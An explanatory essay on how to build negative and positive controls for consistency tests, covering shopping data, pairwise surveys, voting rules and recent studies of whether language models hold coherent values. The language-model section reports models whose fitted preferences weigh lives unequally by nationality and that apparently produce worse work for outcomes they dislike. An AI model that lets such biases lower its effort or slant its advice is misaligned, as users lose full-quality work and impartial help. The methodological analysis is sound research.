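Dean and Martin studied two years of food and drink purchases by 977 households in Denver, grouped into beverages, meals and snacks. Only 31% of the households satisfied GARP exactly, so Dean and Martin also measured how close the others came. They found the cheapest set of contradictory comparisons to discard, as a share of the household's spending. The average was 0.16%, but random shoppers with the same budgets averaged only 0.45%, so a score near zero can be misleading as evidence of rationality. The exact test was more informative,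 because only about 10% of random shoppers passed it.

When Dean and Martin used 38 product categories instead of three, the random shoppers appeared more rational than the people. Making their choices consistent required discarding only 0.01% of spending, against 0.18% for the households. To violate GARP, a shopper has to favour goods when they are relatively expensive, and someone who spreads spending over 38 categories rarely favours any of them strongly. Real households bought from about eight categories a month, so their spending was more concentrated and could violate GARP more easily.

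Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that if the number of shopping trips is fixed and relative prices vary enough, the share of possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In simulations with realistic price variation and ten trips, more than 90% of random behaviour passed once there were nine goods. Even with 50 trips, 95% passed once there were 20 goods.

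A researcher can make the test stricter by assuming that preferences within one group of goods do not depend on what the shopper buys from other groups. With 24 goods and ten trips, almost all random behaviour satisfies GARP. If the researcher divides the goods into six groups of four and requires consistency within each group as well as overall, at most 7% passes. But a sensible shopper can also fail the stricter test, for example if she wants more butter in the weeks when she buys more bread.

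When Dean and Martin tested the combined purchases of many households as if one shopper had made them, the total looked extremely rational even though the separate households did not. Dean and Martin attribute little meaning to this result because the test had very low power on such data. Consistent total spending in a city would therefore be no reason to think that its residents wanted the same things.

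A better test of shared preferences keeps each person's choices separate and checks whether one ranking could explain them all. Dean and Martin tried this with 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone, treating their 720 monthly baskets as the choices of a single shopper. They had to discard almost 12% of spending to remove the contradictions. Pools of random shoppers required discarding 8.12% on average, and all 50 required less than the real pool, presumably because people with firm but different tastes contradict one another more than people with none. This method can therefore indicate that a group has no common preference.

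### How many comparisons a test needs

Most questionnaires about values have no prices, but a tester can check consistency by asking people to choose between options two at a time. Suppose a city asks a resident to compare playgrounds with meadows, meadows with sports pitches, and playgrounds with sports pitches. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular, such as preferring playgrounds to meadows, meadows to pitches, and pitches to playgrounds. A resident who flips a coin for each question will therefore give a consistent ranking 75% of the time.

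For n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and so 2 to the power n(n−1)/2 equally likely patterns of coin flips. Each of the n! possible rankings produces exactly one of these patterns. The chance of a consistent ranking is n! divided by the number of patterns:

| Options | Comparisons | Possible patterns | Consistent patterns | Chance of passing by coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
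| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

Extra options make this test harder to pass because each one adds comparisons with every existing option. In the shopping test, extra goods left the number of shopping trips unchanged and made the test easier to pass.

With three options, a high pass rate is weak evidence that residents have firm rankings. If 40% of residents have firm rankings and the other 60% flip coins, 85% will pass. With six options, about 41% of the same residents would pass, which is close to the true share with firm rankings.

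A tester probably wants at least six options to judge one person. If she is judging hundreds of people individually, she probably wants seven, because about 22 in every 1,000 people who choose by coin flip will pass with six. She can use fewer options to judge a group, provided she compares the group's pass rate with the pass rate for coin flips. If 95% of 500 residents are consistent about four options, chance is not a plausible explanation.

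The comparisons also have to overlap. If 15 questions cover every pair of six options, 2.2% of coin-flippers pass. If the 15 questions instead cover every pair within five unrelated sets of three options, 24% pass. If they compare 16 options in a chain, each only with the next, everyone passes because no answers can contradict each other. Shopping data can have the same weakness. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes that such data often lack power because the budgets do not cross enough. If one month's budget allows everything that another month's does and more, no pair of purchases from those months can violate GARP.

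*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, shows how much harder a test is to pass by chance when it links more choices. Random choices passed one of its small tests 42.7% of the time, but passed the corresponding full test about twice in ten million.

A test this strict will also fail people who do have stable preferences. Suppose a resident has a firm ranking of six options but flips a coin on one question in ten because her attention wanders. She will get 5% of the answers wrong, and her answers will form a consistent ranking only about 61% of the time. The tester can allow a mistake or two, but must allow the random choosers the same number. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, allowing two errors raised the random pass rate on the small test from 42.7% to 59.1%. On the full test, the rate rose from about two in ten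 million to a still negligible nine or so in a million. The tester can therefore allow some errors on a long questionnaire, but usually not on a short one.

### Harder controls than a coin

Few people choose entirely at random, so doing better than a random chooser may not show much. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) makes only part of a simulated shopper's spending random and varies the size of that part to show how much randomness a test can detect. A test that nearly always detects a fully random shopper might still miss one who spends a fifth of her money at random.

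Another option is to build artificial people from real choices. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, did this with data from two experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and someone else. In the other, they chose between gambles with larger prizes and gambles with better odds. For each budget, the researchers gave an artificial participant the choice of a randomly selected real one. This keeps the choices that people commonly make but breaks the link between one person's choices on different budgets. In a narrower version, they drew mainly from participants who had chosen similarly on the other budgets. These are the shares that satisfied GARP:

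| Chooser | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 91% | 56% |
| Uniformly random | 25% | 9% |
| Resampled from all participants | 23% | 25% |
| Resampled from very similar participants | 85% | 56% |

When people divided money, ordinary resampling was no harder for them to beat than uniform choice. For the gambles, replacing uniform choice with resampling reduced the gap between people and the control from 47 percentage points to 31. By this fairer comparison, participants were less consistent than the uniform control had suggested.

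The tests look almost worthless in the last row because the artificial participants are near copies of real ones. If the researchers draw only from people who chose almost identically elsewhere, the artificial participants inherit whatever preferences those people had. They therefore fail as a negative control, which has to lack what the test is meant to detect. Andreoni and colleagues accept that drawing too narrowly understates the test's power and drawing too widely exaggerates it. They know of no best setting and suggest reporting how the result changes across the range.

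Ordinary resampling fails in a similar way if the question is whether people share values. If all 500 residents rank playgrounds above meadows and meadows above pitches, swapping answers between them produces artificial residents with the same ranking. The control then still contains the shared preference it was supposed to remove. Generating the answers with coin flips removes that preference, though it makes the artificial residents less lifelike.

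Habits are a different problem because they can satisfy a consistency test perfectly. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears, whatever the prices, never violates GARP. In the experiment on dividing money, 28% of participants kept everything every time. They may have been selfish or wanted to finish quickly, but in either case their choices were very unlikely to violate GARP.

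A respondent who always takes the first option can be just as consistent. If the city's form lists each pair alphabetically, her answers form a perfect ranking, with meadows above playgrounds and playgrounds above sports pitches. Adding more options will not expose her, since alphabetical order has no cycles. If the city randomises the order within each pair, her answers become random, and with six options she has a 2.2% chance of producing a consistent ranking. If it asks every question twice with the order reversed, she will contradict herself every time. A tester can check for this before recruiting anyone by running a simulated first-option chooser through the exact form planned for the survey.

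## Tests on the preferences of language models

The consistency tests that economists devised for consumers are easy to run on language models, because a researcher can ask one model hundreds of thousands of questions, repeat each question and reverse the order of the options every time. Since 2025, several groups have used such questions to test whether models have values of their own. Interpreting the results requires knowing how a responder without values would score, and the groups checked this to very different degrees.

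### Forced choices and a fitted utility

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which included "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times with the two outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

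They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one comparison to the next, following a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The value in the brackets is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the language model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, and the researchers check them on pairs they left out.

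The fit improved steadily as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also gave firmer answers. For the largest, the chance of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% if the choices were made by coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the fitted values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

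The researchers ran two comparisons that resemble negative controls. In the first, they asked the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and with other changes. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated utilities did not. In the second, they tested whether models value some things as a means to others, using scenarios in which one state leads to another with a stated probability. The utilities fitted this pattern well when the probabilities were realistic. The version with unrealistic probabilities, in which hard work might reduce the chance of a promotion, is a good negative control, and the fit there was much worse.

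Neither comparison runs a responder without preferences through the whole procedure. The random utilities enter only after the forced choices and the fitting, the stages most likely to create a false appearance of order.

A more demanding control would be a program that always picks the longer description. It would give the same answer in both orders and never produce a cycle, and a Thurstonian model would fit its choices almost perfectly. It might also pass the translation test, since long sentences tend to stay long when translated. A program that picked the alphabetically earlier description would pass the same tests in English but fail the translation test. Both programs choose consistently without wanting anything. They could not easily account for GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries, because those descriptions differ mainly in the country and the number. But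 they show that a good fit is weak evidence of values when the descriptions differ in other ways, such as length.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that different models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Some of the agreement probably comes from easy questions, because any two capable models will rank a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike. To test whether models share contested values, one could repeat the comparison using only outcomes that people disagree about.

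### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Philosophers have often pointed out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome taken from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Each set formed a seven-step "value ladder" with the original outcome in the middle. For example, a ladder might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed.

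Each ladder then went through two tests. In the first, the model compared the steps with one another, and its answer was correct if it preferred the higher step. In the second, it compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. Each pair had 20 trials, ten in each order, for a total of about 420,000 questions per model.

The second test, which Ajayi and colleagues call strict monotonicity, gives a curve for each ladder and outside statement, showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps over that statement. A coherent model's curve should never fall as the steps improve. If a model picks step 4 over an outside statement in 50% of trials but step 5 in only 48%, the curve fails the test.

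On average, models gave the correct answer in 97.3% of comparisons within ladders, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell, with individual models ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. A model can agree that step 5 is better than step 4 and still choose step 4 more often when it compares each with something else. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

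The figure of 59.5% is less bad than it sounds, because a curve fails if it dips at any of six steps. If dips occurred independently, a chance of about 8% at each step would produce this figure. The lowest score came from a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. The researchers scored this model using the probabilities it assigned to the answers, which may produce more tiny dips than counting answers does. Without this model, the average is 62.8%.

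There are two reasons to be careful about the contrast between the tests. The researchers had discarded every ladder whose order GPT-5.5 could not recover, so high accuracy within ladders was partly a result of the selection. Some of the remaining ladders may also be flawed. When GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended property, nine of the 146 ladders passed outright, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers counted the inconclusive ladders as passes. A model might sensibly rank a step lower if its wording introduced another drawback. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

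The study's results also only partly support the claim that coherence rises with scale. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3% on strict monotonicity, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised all three scores, the smallest model's to 58.2%. It also slightly raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

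Scores for particular subjects are less reliable. Ajayi and colleagues found less coherence on religion and personal freedom than on life and species, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom remained after the checks.

### What a responder that always answers "A" would score

A program that answers "A" to every question would pass the strict monotonicity test on all 3,000 curves and score higher than every model in the study. The ladder statement comes first in half of the trials, so the program picks it half the time and its success rate is 50% at every step. Its curves are therefore flat, and they pass because they never fall.

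Ajayi and colleagues do not report running such a program, but they define their other measures precisely enough to work out how it would score. One is a trend test, which checks whether the choices in a curve rise significantly from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Another is a regression that predicts the model's choices from the step on the ladder and which outside statement was used. The researchers fit it to 80% of the pairs and test it on the rest. Its score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 50%.

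As a negative control, the researchers shuffled the step labels 200 times and refitted the regression each time. Shuffling leaves the model's answers and the outside statements unchanged but removes any link between the answers and the quality of the step. The average score fell from 91.8% to 66.4%. It stayed above 50% because some outside statements are easier to beat than others, and the regression could still use those differences. Without the shuffled runs, a reader might have attributed the whole difference between 50% and 91.8% to the ladders.

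The table compares the models with the program that always answers "A" and with one that flips a coin on every trial.

| Measure | Average of the models | Always "A" | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct comparisons within ladders | 97.3% | 50% | about 50% |
| Curves that never fall | 59.5% | 100% | about 0.2% |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 77.2% | 0% | about 5% |
| Regression score, real labels | 91.8% | 50% | about 50% |
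| Regression score, shuffled labels | 66.4% | 50% | about 50% |

The always-"A" program passes only the second measure, strict monotonicity, which Ajayi and colleagues treat as primary. A tester who tried only a coin-flipper would find this measure extremely demanding and might never notice that a constant answer passes it.

This affects how to read the ranking of real models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest strict monotonicity, with 80.1% of its curves never falling, but the smallest share of curves with a significant upward trend, at 58.0%. Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat. The smallest GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the opposite profile, with 25.3% of its curves never falling and 86.1% rising significantly. Opus 4.6 is not answering "A" every time, since it was correct in 98.2% of comparisons within ladders. Its curves are more likely flat because it often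 ranks the outside statement above or below all seven steps. That is a coherent opinion, but a flat curve doesn't show whether the model responds to improvements.

A simple fix would be to count a curve as coherent only if it never falls and ends higher than it starts. The always-"A" program would then score zero. The researcher could set the flat curves aside as uninformative, or choose outside statements closer in value to the ladder.

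### One noisy ranking or several

A model that sometimes prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might have a single ranking but make random mistakes. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. They used four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers and ask which of two US cities is more populous and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars.

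Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. It should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. If it does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

Even a model with a single ranking will show some shortfalls by chance, so the researchers estimated how large these would be. They scored each item by the share of comparisons it won, then fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' scores into a probability of winning. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many comparisons as the real data, and measured the shortfalls. The simulations are in effect a negative control,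 because they show how a responder with one ranking and random noise would answer.

The real shortfalls were larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. They were still larger when the researchers analysed each prompt wording and option order separately, so a preference for the first option did not cause the difference. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

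Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the choices, whatever the noise. Their null assumes, however, that every item is equally noisy, and the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used does not. Take three outcomes with mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The first two have a variance of 0.5, and the third, about which the model is very unsure, has a variance of 8.5. The formula gives these probabilities:

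- The first beats the second 84% of the time.
- The second beats the third 63% of the time.
- The first beats the third 75% of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 84% in the last comparison, so a single ranking has failed the test. The result therefore does not refute the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. A cycle would refute it, because under their formula the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The athlete, the executive and the old woman form such a cycle. Comparing the number of cycles with the number expected by chance would test the two accounts more directly.

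### Several orderings of American cities

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several internally consistent rankings, and that the apparent contradictions come from mixing them. Voters with consistent rankings can produce a circular majority in an election in the same way.

Their mixture model first selects one of up to five rankings, each with its own probability. With some probability, it then chooses between the two items at random, which allows for cases where the language model has no preference. Otherwise it chooses according to the items' scores in the selected ranking. The researchers report an effective number of rankings, which accounts for how probable each ranking is. Two equally probable rankings count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4.

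The researchers checked the method on artificial data. When they generated choices from one ranking, the method recovered it almost perfectly, and it worked well for up to four rankings. The single-ranking test is a useful negative control, since a method that always found several rankings would have failed it. But the artificial choices came from the same equations as the mixture model, and the researchers do not report testing a single ranking with some very uncertain items, which is the case most likely to mislead the method.

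On real data, the mixture usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But it does not account for all the contradictions. Gemma 4 31B had larger excess shortfalls on the moral dilemmas than GPT-OSS 20B, yet the method found one ranking for Gemma and 3.86 for GPT-OSS. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess of any model, and the method again found only one ranking. In these cases, either something other than a mixture is causing the contradictions or the method is missing some rankings.

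The city task is the most informative for judging whether the rankings reflect values, because the cities have one true order that doesn't depend on anyone's values. If a method finds several rankings, they must come from the model's ignorance or confusion, or from the method itself. The method found one ranking each for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, almost exactly one for Qwen 3.6, and between 2.18 and 4.86 for the other four models. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

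The seven models averaged 2.8 effective rankings on moral dilemmas, 2.4 on half-lives, 2.3 on cities and 2.0 on jokes. Some of the fits were poor, so small differences mean little. OLMo had twice as many effective rankings of cities as of potential crash victims. If the city result is the baseline, most of the plurality in the moral dilemmas is what one would expect on a question unrelated to values.

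Chawla and colleagues attribute the rankings in the factual tasks to "structured confusion" and those in the moral and humorous tasks to a plurality of values. The number of rankings cannot distinguish between these sources, so the argument has to rest on the rankings' content. In the human data from the Moral Machine, the main ranking (59% of choices) favored children and pregnant women, and the second (26%) favored doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4's only ranking was similar to the first, with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's two rankings matched neither human pattern, and the researchers could not interpret them clearly. Gemma 3's rankings might therefore reflect confusion similar to DeepSeek's about Denver, rather than a plurality of values.

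Asking each model to explain its choices under each ranking would help, as would looking for the rankings in its internal activity. Chawla and colleagues suggest both but leave them for later work.

### Indifference and refusal

A real model may answer "A" in both orders because it is indifferent between the options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, it chose whichever was listed first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it always chose the car. They argue that models choose the first option to express indifference when the instructions forbid them to say so. Across many models, counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

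We would also expect that improvement if the model simply had a bias towards "A" that decided its answer whenever its preference was weak. The two explanations differ on whether the model has a slight preference that the bias conceals. Forced choices cannot distinguish these explanations because they allow no neutral answer. Adding "no preference" as a third option would let the model abstain, but a tester would have to check that the model did not choose it just because it came last.

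Discarding refusals can also create a ranking from very few answers. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or announce that they are choosing at random. Both they and Ajayi's team discard replies without a valid choice. Suppose a model declines to answer 90 of 100 questions about whom to sacrifice and names the executive in the other ten. With the refusals discarded, it appears to sacrifice the executive every time. Researchers could avoid this by publishing the refusal rate beside each preference.

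Such doubts predate the work on utilities. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compared language models' survey answers with official US statistics and found systematic distortions, as Chawla and colleagues note. When they randomised the order of the options, the answers resembled uniform guessing. Guessing cannot explain the more recent results, because researchers can now predict most of a model's choices from its earlier ones.

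### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models will work for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

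Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because in three of the areas the outcomes included a number of lives, and the models almost always preferred to save more members of the same group. A program that picked the larger number would have predicted many of the choices. But the policies had no such numbers, and accuracy on them was still 92.1%.

The researchers then asked the models to write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and to translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The model wrote two versions for every task, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without seeing the outcomes.

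If the preferences motivated the models, the versions written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the pairs that had a winner, which is consistent with chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

To check that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it, Zhou and Ackerman added positive controls. In one, they kept the stakes the same and ended one of the prompts with a plea for maximum effort. In another, they told the model that it was either "world-class" or merely "skilled". They also compared prompts that would fund something harmful with prompts that had no sponsor. The results are shares of the pairs with a winner, with 95% confidence intervals:

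| Version expected to differ | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome low in the model's ranking | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also measurably changed the texts. For example, reports on technical failures became about 66 words longer, and translations became more fluent. The preferred outcomes produced no such differences that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

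The plea shows that the judges could detect better writing, but it is an imperfect match for the incentive because it tells the model directly to write well, while the prospect of helping pandas only gives it a reason to. The harmful outcomes are a closer match because they appear in the same sentence of the prompt as the preferred ones, and the models evidently responded to them. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, and may never have trained them to work harder for a good cause. A stronger positive control would be a model deliberately trained to write better when a particular charity stood to benefit.

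Zhou and Ackerman chose tasks on which effort makes a difference. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that a similar plea had not improved scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The main experiment could therefore use only tasks on which the plea worked, so the plea's success there was not a surprise.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the null result. One was that the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough. In that case, writing quality should have risen with the difference in utility, but there was no significant trend. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. Results for the 10% of pairs with the largest differences did favour the preferred outcome, by 57.3% to 42.7%. According to the forum post, this came entirely from the political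 policies and seemed to reflect poor work for policies the model disliked, much as with the harmful outcomes. If so, some preferences do affect behaviour, but only by making the model's work worse when it dislikes the outcome.

The models could have done better work for the outcomes they preferred, since that work was no better than their ordinary work, and the plea for effort had led to clearly better work. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference on the essay task, the only one where the researchers tried it.

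A reader of the post suggested that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same fake competitions still changed the models' work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This is a reasonable answer, though a model might treat a request to fund bioweapons as a warning sign even in a story it does not believe. Another reader proposed a more natural setting, such as a student who needs help passing a class and hopes for a career saving pandas. The reply was that realism does matter, but more elaborate stories can reveal what the researcher wants.

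A third reader asked how people would behave in the same experiment. The researchers had no human comparison, which they said was beyond the project's scope and budget. A comparison would be valuable because nobody knows whether a professional translator would produce a visibly better page for 60 pandas than for one cockroach. If people also showed no difference, the test would be a poor way to detect desires in either people or models.

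The study also does not rule out a small effect. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, and the confidence interval for the rest extends to 53.6%. The study does rule out an effect close in size to the plea's.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that it will act on those preferences elsewhere. They therefore argue that an objectionable ranking is not necessarily dangerous. That inference needs more support, since a model can do harm without trying harder at anything. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested gave the answer with the highest fitted utility to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused.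 A city that asked such a model to recommend a charity could therefore receive advice shaped by the model's preferences, even if the model would not write a better essay to get that charity funded.

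## Tests on methods that combine many people's views

Random voters can serve as a negative control for a voting rule, as random shoppers did for tests of consistent spending. The voters share no values, so a clear winner can come only from chance and the rule. With three options, majority voting produces a clear winner more than nine times in ten.

### Winners from random ballots

Majority voting does sometimes fail to find a winner. Suppose three neighbours rank three uses for an empty plot:

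| Neighbour | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | garden | café | car park |
| Emil | café | car park | garden |
| Farid | car park | garden | café |

Two of the three neighbours prefer the garden to the café, two prefer the café to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the garden. Whichever use they pick, a majority prefers another. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) uses the same pattern to introduce the Condorcet paradox, also known as a majority cycle. These neighbours have no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats each of the others head to head.

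A cycle is a form of abstention because the majority comparisons produce no winner. Cycles are too rare to be a useful warning that voters have nothing in common. Each of the three neighbours can rank the options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations of ballots, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Three people who rank at random therefore have a Condorcet winner 94.4% of the time.

Adding voters changes this surprisingly little. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) uses the standard name for the assumption that every voter picks a ranking at random, "impartial culture". *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a general formula for what happens under this assumption as the number of voters grows. With three options, the calculation is short:

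- Give each voter a score of +1 if she ranks A above B and −1 if she doesn't, and a separate score in the same way for A and C. A random voter puts A first or last two thirds of the time, and her two scores then match. They differ the other third of the time, so the correlation between them is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3.
- With many voters, the two totals follow normal curves with the same correlation. A wins if both totals are positive, which has a probability of 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or 0.304.
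- B and C have the same chance, and no two options can both win, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is 3 × 0.304, or 91.2%.

With three options, random voters produce a cycle only about 8.8% of the time. With four, they still produce a Condorcet winner in about 82% of elections.

Cycles are more informative over many votes. If a city held 100 votes on three options each and its residents ranked the options at random, it should expect about nine cycles. The chance of having none would be about one in 10,000, so an absence of cycles would show that the residents were not voting at random. They could still disagree, because people who disagree only about where to be on a single scale, such as low to high taxes, never produce a cycle.

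The size of the majority is a better guide. In a random election with 1,001 voters, the share who prefer one option to another usually falls within two or three percentage points of 50%. If the city required a winner to get at least 55% in each head-to-head contest, fewer than 1 in 400 random elections would produce a winner. The same requirement would make no difference for a committee of nine, because even the narrowest majority, five to four, is above 55%.

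Cycles are also most likely in narrow contests. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* shows that when an election is almost a three-way tie, the probability of a cycle reaches its maximum of about 25%, the same as if a separate coin flip decided each of the three pairwise contests.

### Measuring agreement before combining it

Some methods test for agreement before they combine anything. Kendall's W, a statistic for rankings, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone gave the same ranking. If m people rank n options, a researcher adds up the ranks each option received and calculates

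W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each option's total and the average total. In the budget example, the rebate and the library each have a rank total of 19, and the bus route has 16. The average is 18, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and W is 72/1,944, or 0.04. Nine people who ranked three policies at random would score at least this high 81% of the time. The town would find no evidence of agreement, even though majority voting gave it a winner.

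This comparison with random rankings is a built-in negative control, and it matters most in small groups. For random rankings by m people, W averages 1/m, which is 0.2 for five people and 0.001 for 1,000. A reader who sees only "W = 0.2" can't tell whether it reflects chance or real agreement.

In a large group, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat a statistically significant result as strong agreement. Suppose 1,000 people rank five options and W is 0.01. Random rankings would produce a value this high less than once in ten million times, so the result is highly significant. Yet the average correlation between two people's rankings is only 0.009, which is too low to justify announcing a shared priority. The test rules out random ranking, but a city has to decide separately how much agreement it needs.

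Like other pooled measures, W can be equally low for a deadlocked group and an indifferent one. If 250 athletes all rank five policies in one order and 250 stargazers all rank them in the reverse order, every policy gets the same rank total and W is 0.

Anthropologists use cultural consensus analysis to test whether a group shares one set of beliefs about a subject and, if so, to estimate what those beliefs are. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study of food preferences, describes the steps. The researcher calculates how closely each pair of people's answers agree and puts the results in a table with one row and one column per person. She then computes the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each underlying pattern accounts for. If the largest is at least three times the second largest, she concludes that the group shares one set of beliefs.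 She then estimates the shared answers, giving more weight to people who agree more with the rest.

The method doesn't have to produce an answer. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank*, which analysed the answers of 392 people, treats a ratio below 3 between the largest and second-largest eigenvalues as a sign that there may be no clear cultural model. Random answers should also give a ratio below 3 if there are enough questions, because no one pattern stands out and the two eigenvalues are close together.

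According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, the method assumes that there is one common truth, that people answer independently and make up an answer when they don't know it, and that all the questions are on one topic. Deliberately breaking these assumptions is a good way to build harder controls than random answers.

Suppose 100 people have no opinions but each answers yes to 80% of 50 questions, regardless of what is asked. Any two of them will give matching answers 68% of the time. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, which asked 135 people 234 questions, corrected its matches for the 50% chance of matching by guessing. The same correction would turn 68% into an agreement score of 0.36 for every pair. One pattern would then dominate the table of agreement scores, with an eigenvalue ratio of about ten to one, and the result would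 be wrongly read as a shared belief that the answer to every question is yes. The covariance method in the West Bank study should avoid this error, because it compares how people's answers vary around their own averages.

However, the covariance method has trouble with opposed camps. If half the group says yes wherever the other half says no, a person's camp predicts all their answers, so one pattern accounts for everyone's answers and the ratio is very large. The Bangladesh study describes a second check, that everyone should be positively related to the main pattern. This check would catch the problem because half the group would be negatively related to that pattern.

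A minority is harder to detect. If 80 people share one set of answers and 20 share an unrelated set, the largest eigenvalue is about four times the second largest, so the group passes at a threshold of 3. At that threshold, up to a quarter of a group can share a different set of answers without causing a failure. The 20 people would score near zero on knowledge of the culture, which makes them look ignorant when they actually disagree.

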